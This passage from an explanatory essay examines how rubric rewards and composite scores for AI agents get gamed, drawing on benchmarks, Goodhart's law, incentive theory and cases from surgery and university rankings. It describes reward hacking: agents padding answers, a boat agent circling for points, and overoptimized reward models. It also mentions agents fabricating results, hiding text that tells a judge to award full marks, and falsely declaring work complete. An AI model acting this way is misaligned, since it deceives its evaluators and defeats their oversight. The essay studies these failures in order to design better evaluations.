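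In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description. It ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the whole group. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The researchers also tried several variants, each trained three times:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
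| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

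Giving critical criteria triple weight did not help, and neither did shorter answers. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. But ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers point out that ProRubric's reward is still a sum across groups, so the model can gain by adding material. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters.

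Partial credit and a single overall mark from 1 to 10 both worked about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the table doesn't show that such groups are necessary. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

The rubric's content mattered too. Adding one criterion to the plain sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, compared with 8.9 for grouping alone. Under this criterion, the model had to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The researchers keep it out of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria. Still, the result suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues were partly right about missing criteria. ProRubric with the extra criterion did best of the grouped versions, at 43.1.

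The size of these effects depends on the judge. When scored by a second judge from the same family as the training judge, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness only from 78.0 to 69.8, and training with ProRubric lowered it to 75.9. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum, but only one of them preferred ProRubric's model to the untrained one.

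A simpler method did better on appropriateness. When the model imitated example answers that had scored well on rubrics, its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. However, it lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

### Testing a reward before training

The researchers also tested the rewards without training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

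| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning added about one point under every rule, so differences of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its key advice but mentioned one more item would score higher. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for mentioning items, and the failure clauses penalized needless tests.

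But deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly, even under ProRubric, possibly because many of the groups had already failed. Once a group's score is zero, further mistakes in it can't lower the score. A gate on integrity has the same defect, because an agent that has invented one result receives no further penalty for inventing a second.

A developer could run a similar test on a scientific agent's reward before any training. Useful edits might include adding an irrelevant figure, deleting a control experiment, or replacing the results table with a wrong one.

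### Mixed results in science

The researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the fields, they scored answers on four general criteria, including whether the answer addressed the main request first and avoided unnecessary material. Training on the weighted sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

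In science, ProRubric reduced the loss to 3.7 points. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered only 2.6 points in the one run reported, so most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting as well as grouping. ProRubric had no clear advantage on science benchmarks. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of research questions, the 4B model scored 61.1 with ProRubric and 62.9 with the sum. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it scored 43.9 with ProRubric and 44.7 with the sum.

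Judge models disagreed about whether training on the sum had improved the science answers. When given no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer in almost every pair where it picked a winner, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model's answer in 90%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighted those qualities differently.

Science criteria are harder to satisfy by merely naming items. A typical one asks for the derivation of a threshold energy. Naming an item without doing more left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edits. But adding correct, unrequested material still earned 10.8 points, so a scientific agent trained on such a reward might learn to pad its reports with genuine but unnecessary analyses.

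### Zero for a failed core item

Strict rules are easier to use when the evaluator only ranks finished agents. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. An agent receives the notebooks and data that a laboratory had at a certain point, designs its own experiments within a budget, and submits a report. Another AI agent plays the laboratory, returning recorded readings where they exist and otherwise using programs fitted to the laboratory's data.

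Most rubric items check either that the report gives the right answer or that the agent reached it from evidence it obtained during the run. Each task has a few core items, and a run scores 0 if its report misses full credit on any of them. This rule can make both a correct result and sound work necessary for a nonzero score. With no budget for experiments, neither of the two models tested passed any task.

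In one task, a test for sugar in oysters reads about 30% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out as the cause, and never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample. Under a weighted sum, the report could still have earned points for everything else.

The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100, while routes that experts extracted from the records averaged 97.8. The agents' scores on individual tasks seem to be mostly either 0 or close to 100, since most averages over the five troubleshooting tasks are multiples of 20. An average of 45.0 therefore roughly means that the agent solved a little under half of the tasks, whereas PaperBench's overall scores had no such simple meaning.

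One wrong verdict can now change a task score by 100 points, which moves the average over 52 tasks by nearly two points. Wan and Zhu therefore run two more checks on every core item that receives full credit, and give the item 0 if either check fails. This catches undeserved passes but also makes wrongful failures more likely. Suppose a task has three core items and the judge wrongly rejects a satisfied item 5% of the time, independently at each check. Checking each item once would fail 14% of the reports that satisfy all three items, and checking each item three times would fail 37%.

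The actual judge appears to be much more consistent than that. When it graded the same runs three times, the verdict changed between zero and nonzero for one of 20 Opus 5.5 runs and one of 16 runs by a weaker model. In both cases, a core item was borderline between full and partial credit. Repeating the grading reveals such cases, but defining full credit more clearly would be a better remedy.

### A harmonic mean with an integrity gate

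Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, combine several of these rules. Their 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where one analysis often determines whether the next is valid. An agent must check, for example, that a measuring device is reliable before using its readings to judge a factory process. If the check fails, the agent should stop or take another route. The reward for a task is

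R = H × (1 − U) × I.

H is the harmonic mean of four scores: method recall (whether the agent ran the required analyses), method precision (whether it avoided unnecessary ones), numerical accuracy, and the share of correct decisions about whether to continue. U is a penalty for violating statistical assumptions. I is an integrity gate that equals 0 if the agent accesses data the environment was withholding, and 1 otherwise.

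In one task, inspectors disagree too often about which circuit boards are faulty, and a second study shows that rewriting their instructions has not solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra recognised this in its report, but analysed the production data anyway. It scored 1 for recall, 0.333 for precision, 1 for numerical accuracy and 0.5 for its decisions, so

H = 4 / (1/1 + 1/0.333 + 1/1 + 1/0.5) = 0.571.

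An ordinary average would have given 0.708. The harmonic mean gives a lower score, 0.571, but that is still high for an agent that failed the decision the task was designed to test. When the instructions said that stopping could be a valid way to finish, the same agent stopped and scored 1.000.

The 13 agents chose correctly in 92% of matched decisions where the evidence allowed them to continue, but in only 19% where it required them to stop or change course. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average reward, 0.662, although it chose correctly in only 23% of the decisions that required stopping or changing course. One reason is that the benchmark uses the harmonic mean within each task but an ordinary average across tasks. In 48 of the 97 tasks, the correct route never requires the agent to stop or change course, and high scores on these tasks offset low scores on the others. Peng and colleagues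 report the two success rates separately, which makes the problem visible.

They also recalculated the ranking under 11 other formulas. Ten of these, including arithmetic and geometric means and the minimum, kept the same top three and moved no agent more than two places. Scoring only the decisions moved some agents by three places. Removing the integrity gate changed nothing, since no agent had accessed withheld data. As with changes of weights, this stability is weak evidence about what a model would learn if developers trained it without the gate.

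A strict rule also has to define the error correctly. Peng and colleagues count any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent withholds the result. Experts reviewed 32 such failures and found that 17 of the reports relied on invalid evidence. The other 15 withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A gate on this criterion would have given all 32 reports a score of zero.

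### Sparse rewards and arbitrary thresholds

In training, strict rules bring back the problem of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. This happened in about two thirds of the groups when ProRubric treated all the criteria for a question as a single unit. Even so, appropriateness stayed the same and coverage fell by only 1.5 points.

How much a gate hinders training depends on how often the model already meets the condition. If it rarely does, most groups will contain only zeros. If it meets the condition nine times in ten, nearly every group will contain several attempts that pass, and the other criteria can still rank them. Developers can therefore probably use a gate on fabrication from the start of training, but should wait to add one on accuracy until the model gets some tasks right.

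Thresholds create another problem, as in *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), which rates how far users can trust an agent. Its total is a weighted sum of ten scores from 0 to 100, and security has a weight of only 0.08. Without further rules, an agent with a security score of 0 and full marks elsewhere would score 92. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the total at 30 if the score for security, faithful use of tool outputs or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower.

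The cap prevents the total of 92, but near the cutoff a tiny difference in the security score now changes the total sharply. With full marks elsewhere, an agent that scores 30.0 for security gets a total of 94.4, while one that scores 29.9 gets 30. No judge can reliably measure a difference of 0.1. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the weights against data, and they give no reason for the cutoff.

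An evaluator could avoid the sudden drop with a gradual penalty, multiplying the weighted sum by accuracy/0.5 whenever accuracy is below 0.5. Run B would then score 0.66 × 0.4 = 0.26, and Run A would keep its 0.64. A run with an accuracy of 0.49 would lose only 2% of its total.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for office and everyday tasks, uses both kinds of rule. A serious safety violation reduces the task score to zero. For the agent's individual steps, the benchmark multiplies the other process scores by a graded score for how well the step serves the goal. Setting the score to zero suits violations that a judge can establish clearly, while multiplying by a graded score suits matters of degree.

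### Separate scores with no total

An evaluator can also publish a profile, the separate scores with no total. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, did this in part when they compared three research assistants on 20 prompts. They treated scientific quality and research execution as two main outcomes of equal standing. Execution covers whether another person could rerun and trace the work. The scores, as percentages of the available points, were:

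| Assistant | Scientific quality | Research execution |
|---|---|---|
| K-Dense BYOK | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Claude Science | 74.8 | 26.0 |
| Biomni Lab | 64.9 | 38.3 |

K-Dense BYOK leads on both outcomes, but a different system comes second on each. The developers also calculate a secondary total out of 100, with 75 points for quality and 25 for execution. On that total, Claude Science comes second with about 62.6, against 58.3 for Biomni Lab. If execution carried more than about 45% of the weight, Biomni Lab would come second.

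The total also hides which criteria gave the winner its lead. K-Dense BYOK and Claude Science ran the same language model, but their totals differ by 18 points. More than half of that gap comes from execution, which has only a quarter of the weight. A researcher who already has good tools for recording analyses might not care about that part of the lead.

A profile does not remove bias from the scores. Brueckner and colleagues developed K-Dense BYOK, designed the rubric and ran the comparison, and their single AI judge could identify from the files which assistant had produced them. They disclose all this and publish the unweighted results for each criterion so that readers can apply their own weights.

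Many readers still want one number. Nag and colleagues justify their total by saying that ten separate scores are hard to compare across many agents. A profile often doesn't settle which option is better, as with Runs A and B. If ten agents had five unrelated scores each, about eight of them on average would have no rival that beat them on every criterion. Real scores are usually correlated, so the number would be smaller, but a laboratory that can afford only one agent would still have to decide which criteria matter most. The training methods described here also need a single reward for each attempt.

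If evaluators publish only a profile, some readers will average the columns, weighting the criteria equally without considering whether they should. It is probably better to also publish a total and the weights at which the ranking changes. A laboratory can then see that Claude Science comes second unless execution gets more than about 45% of the weight, and decide whether it would give execution that much weight.

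## Similar failures of targets in other fields

Surgeons, teachers and universities were rated with published scores long before AI agents were. Economists have studied how such scores fail, and much of their work applies to composite rubric scores.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". A central bank might notice, for example, that inflation follows the growth of one kind of bank deposit. If it then limits those deposits, people may move their money elsewhere, and the relationship no longer holds.

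The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit it to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. This wording sounds like a rule without exceptions, whereas Goodhart described only a tendency. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related point, arguably before Goodhart, when he wrote that the more people use an indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it monitors.

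Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and each could affect a scientific agent's score:

- *Regressional*: the score is partly noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. A laboratory that tries twenty agents once each will probably pick a lucky one. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an agent that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points better than average.
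- *Extremal*: the score tracks quality in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among ordinary reports, those with more caveats may come from more careful agents. If an agent attaches a caveat to every sentence, readers can't tell which ones matter.
- *Causal*: the evaluator acts on something that accompanies quality without producing it. Careful agents may tend to keep long logs, but ordering every agent to write longer logs doesn't improve the experiments.
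- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals manipulates the measure. An agent might hide text in its files that tells the judge to award full marks.

The first two mechanisms require only selection, so they can mislead an evaluator even when nobody is trying to cheat and the agents have never seen the rubric.

### Paying for the measurable task

The economic theory that best fits composite scores comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They study how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In their model, the worker does some work even without a bonus. A bonus on one task increases effort on it but can draw effort away from the others.

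Suppose a researcher divides the day between running experiments, which the laboratory counts, and checking them, which it cannot see. In this example, with invented numbers, each increase in the bonus for experiments leads the researcher to spend two more hours on experiments and one less on checking. The value of the work is the hours of experiments multiplied by the hours of checking, so the work is worthless if either is zero.

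| Bonus for experiments | Hours on experiments | Hours on checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Weak | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Very strong | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The weak bonus works best, and the strong bonus is worse than no bonus. A laboratory that looked only at the number of experiments would see improvement from each row of the table to the next.

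If the laboratory measures the first task exactly, the best bonus rate in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is

α = B₁ − B₂D,

where B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task and B₂ the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. D is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces, which is one half in the example. (The formula also counts the cost of the worker's effort, which the table leaves out and which favours a slightly weaker bonus.) If measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best rate is lower. But if the two tasks help each other, D is negative and the best rate is higher.

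In one version of the model, the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker finds both tasks equally tiring. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder offered such a bonus would hurry and put less effort into careful work and helpful advice, which the homeowner cannot easily measure.

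The weights in a composite score act like the bonus. If the judge can measure computing time exactly but can hardly tell whether the agent tested its assumptions, a higher weight on efficiency may make the science worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A developer could similarly have one agent run experiments and another check them, but would still need some way to measure how well the second agent checks.

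Steven Kerr had described the same problem in a 1975 article, using examples instead of equations. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones often didn't, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Similarly, a judge who penalises missing warnings but never needless ones teaches an agent to add a warning when in doubt.

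The same company gave outstanding employees a 5% raise, above-average ones 4%, and grossly negligent ones 3%. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. In effect, attendance was a gate and good work had almost no weight. Kerr reports that the company did get attendance. The causes he lists for such systems include managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their attention to whatever is most visible.

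Kerr's cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be sensible. This seems right when something besides the reward, such as professional pride, leads people to pursue the second goal. An evaluator who rewards an agent for speed and hopes it will also be careful has to ask what else would make it careful.

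### Bypass surgery in two states

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery, first by hospital and then also by surgeon. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons know things about their patients that the states' formulas leave out, so they can lower their published death rates by turning away people who are sicker than their records suggest. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of these report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

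In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested this with records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They followed bypass patients, whom surgeons can select, and also everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack. They measured illness by each patient's hospital spending and days in hospital during the year before admission.

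After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were 4–5% less ill by these measures than the trend elsewhere would predict, but heart-attack patients as a whole were no less ill. The death rate within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had reported a similar fall and credited the report cards with improving quality, but they had looked only at patients who had the operation.

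The results for all heart-attack patients were much worse. Among those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and second heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points, from a base of 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose clearly with only one of the two starting dates the researchers tried. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them.

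Surgeons therefore gamed the death rate by changing their mix of patients. There was some real improvement, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues use as a stand-in for high quality. They conclude that the report cards did harm on balance, at least in the first few years, but caution that the long-run effects could be better, as hospitals have time to improve and weak surgeons to leave. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke that found both patient selection and better quality when report cards were public.

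A scientific agent that can choose which samples to analyse or which questions to attempt can avoid the difficult ones, just as surgeons can avoid difficult cases. Its average accuracy may rise simply because it skips them.

### Test scores and a university ranking

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

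In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave students answers to questions on statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. She gamed the test score itself, and the students' skills presumably did not improve. This single case doesn't show how often teachers cheat, or how honest teachers respond to test targets. A teacher who replaces essays with arithmetic drills may improve students' arithmetic but weaken their writing. Another might train students in exam technique, which raises scores without adding much knowledge.

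A second test that doesn't affect pay could help distinguish these responses. It would have to differ in form, because exam technique also raises scores on similar tests, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out. The same applies to the tasks a developer sets aside to check an agent during training. If those tasks use the same judge and style of rubric, an agent that has learned what the judge scores highly will do well on them without doing better science.

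Universities face a composite in the full sense. The magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities by a weighted total of indicators, and it takes much of the data from the universities themselves without an audit. Columbia University entered the ranking at 18th in 1988 and had reached 2nd place when one of its mathematics professors, Michael Thaddeus, checked its figures against other sources. Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, found large discrepancies, of which his summary gives several:

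| Indicator | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time share of non-medical faculty | 96.5% | About 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | Between 8 and 11 |

Columbia submitted no data for the next ranking while it reviewed its figures. In September 2022, its provost admitted that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and for the share of faculty with the highest degree in their field (I Love the Upper West Side, *Following controversy, Columbia drops to No. 18 on U.S. News list*). U.S. News also ranks colleges that submit no data (TaxProf Blog, *Columbia's US News ranking plummets from 2 to 18*, 2022), and it placed Columbia 18th.

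Columbia supplied inflated data, whether or not anyone intended to mislead. The ranking doesn't show whether its teaching had improved over the years, and its teaching surely did not get 16 places worse in one year. Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value* (2022) reports that Thaddeus said it would be ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was now "worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley". Different weights would have changed how much the false figures mattered, but only an audit could have corrected them.

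### Boats, reward models and chatbots

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports an early case in AI. Researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race quickly but rewarded it for hitting targets along the route. According to the Manhattan Institute, the agent found a lagoon with three targets and circled there endlessly instead of finishing the race, crashing into other boats and catching fire.

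The targets were meant to help the agent learn, just as partial credit helps a scientific agent that rarely gets a correct result. DeepMind (2020) notes that such intermediate rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means rewarding the change in some measure of progress, such as distance to the finish. Under such a reward, a boat that goes in a circle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. A rubric that awards a point for every control experiment is not potential-based, so an agent could keep gaining points by repeating a trivial control.

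A subtler failure develops gradually as training or selection continues. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then selected answers, or trained a language model, for high scores from a small reward model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true one.

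The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method, picking the best of n answers. For the simpler method the true score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the true score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and return to its starting value at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d). The true score declined more slowly with larger reward models, and more training data also improved it.

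Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this held in its training data, and then reward answers far longer than any it was trained on. Independent, normally distributed errors in the small model would not explain the decline, because the true score would then keep rising, though more slowly than the measured one.

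These experiments are old, and their "true" score came from a model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. The strong form is more likely when errors are long-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. A judge who is slightly generous to everyone may therefore be less dangerous than one who is usually right but occasionally gives full marks to a worthless answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with a rubric and a weak judge.

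Developers can also exploit a score without training on it. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

To measure the effect of this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, chance alone would put the best of 27 identical models about 20 points above their average. Real differences between variants add to this gap. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

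Training on the Arena's own data also helped. Increasing that data from 0% to 70% of a model's training examples raised its win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers have an interest in the outcome because they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. But anyone could repeat the test with identical copies.

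Singh and colleagues show that luck, selective publication and practice on similar questions can raise a score on a preference leaderboard, but they did not measure persuasiveness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it concludes from it that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users.

### How far the comparison goes

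Compensation also occurs in university rankings, because it results from adding weighted scores. Columbia's figures for faculty and class size could raise its total regardless of what its students learned, much as good documentation made up for Run B's wrong conclusions.

Whether an agent shifts effort to the easier criteria depends on whether the criteria compete for its time. An agent with one hour for an experiment may have to skip a check to write a fuller report, but with plenty of time it can do both. Keeping a log might also help an agent notice its mistakes, and then rewarding the log should improve the results too. There is little sign of this in the BIABench runs, where those with better process scores were hardly more accurate.

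The advice to use weak incentives is harder to apply to model training. A researcher on a fixed salary still does some good work, and so does a model before reward training. But with GRPO, the training method described earlier, halving every reward changes nothing because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so only the relative weights matter. To weaken an incentive, a developer has to reduce the criterion's share of the score, drop the criterion, or train for less time. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

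Evaluators can inspect an agent far more closely than a state can inspect its surgeons. A complete log shows which samples an agent dropped, whereas a surgeon's death rate leaves out the patients the surgeon turned away. U.S. News relied on the universities' own figures, but PAPERBENCHX deletes an agent's outputs and regenerates them. These advantages help only if evaluators use them well. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested overlooked some faulty projects even when it had logs and code.

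An evaluator can also repeat a run, which is impossible with an operation or a school year. The same agent can analyse the same data ten times, or analyse one copy with an error and one without. The evaluator can also require the agent to attempt every task, so it can't avoid hard cases as surgeons can. But repetition doesn't close a loophole in the rubric, because the agent can use the loophole every time.

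Finally, surgeons know about the report card and have careers at stake, while an agent that nobody trained on a score may have no incentive to raise it. But most models have already been trained on other scores and may bring habits from that training, such as declaring their work complete. The incentive may also lie with the developer. In Chatbot Arena, companies chose which of their models' scores to publish. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation is therefore that the Arena publish the result of every version a company submits, with no option to withdraw it.
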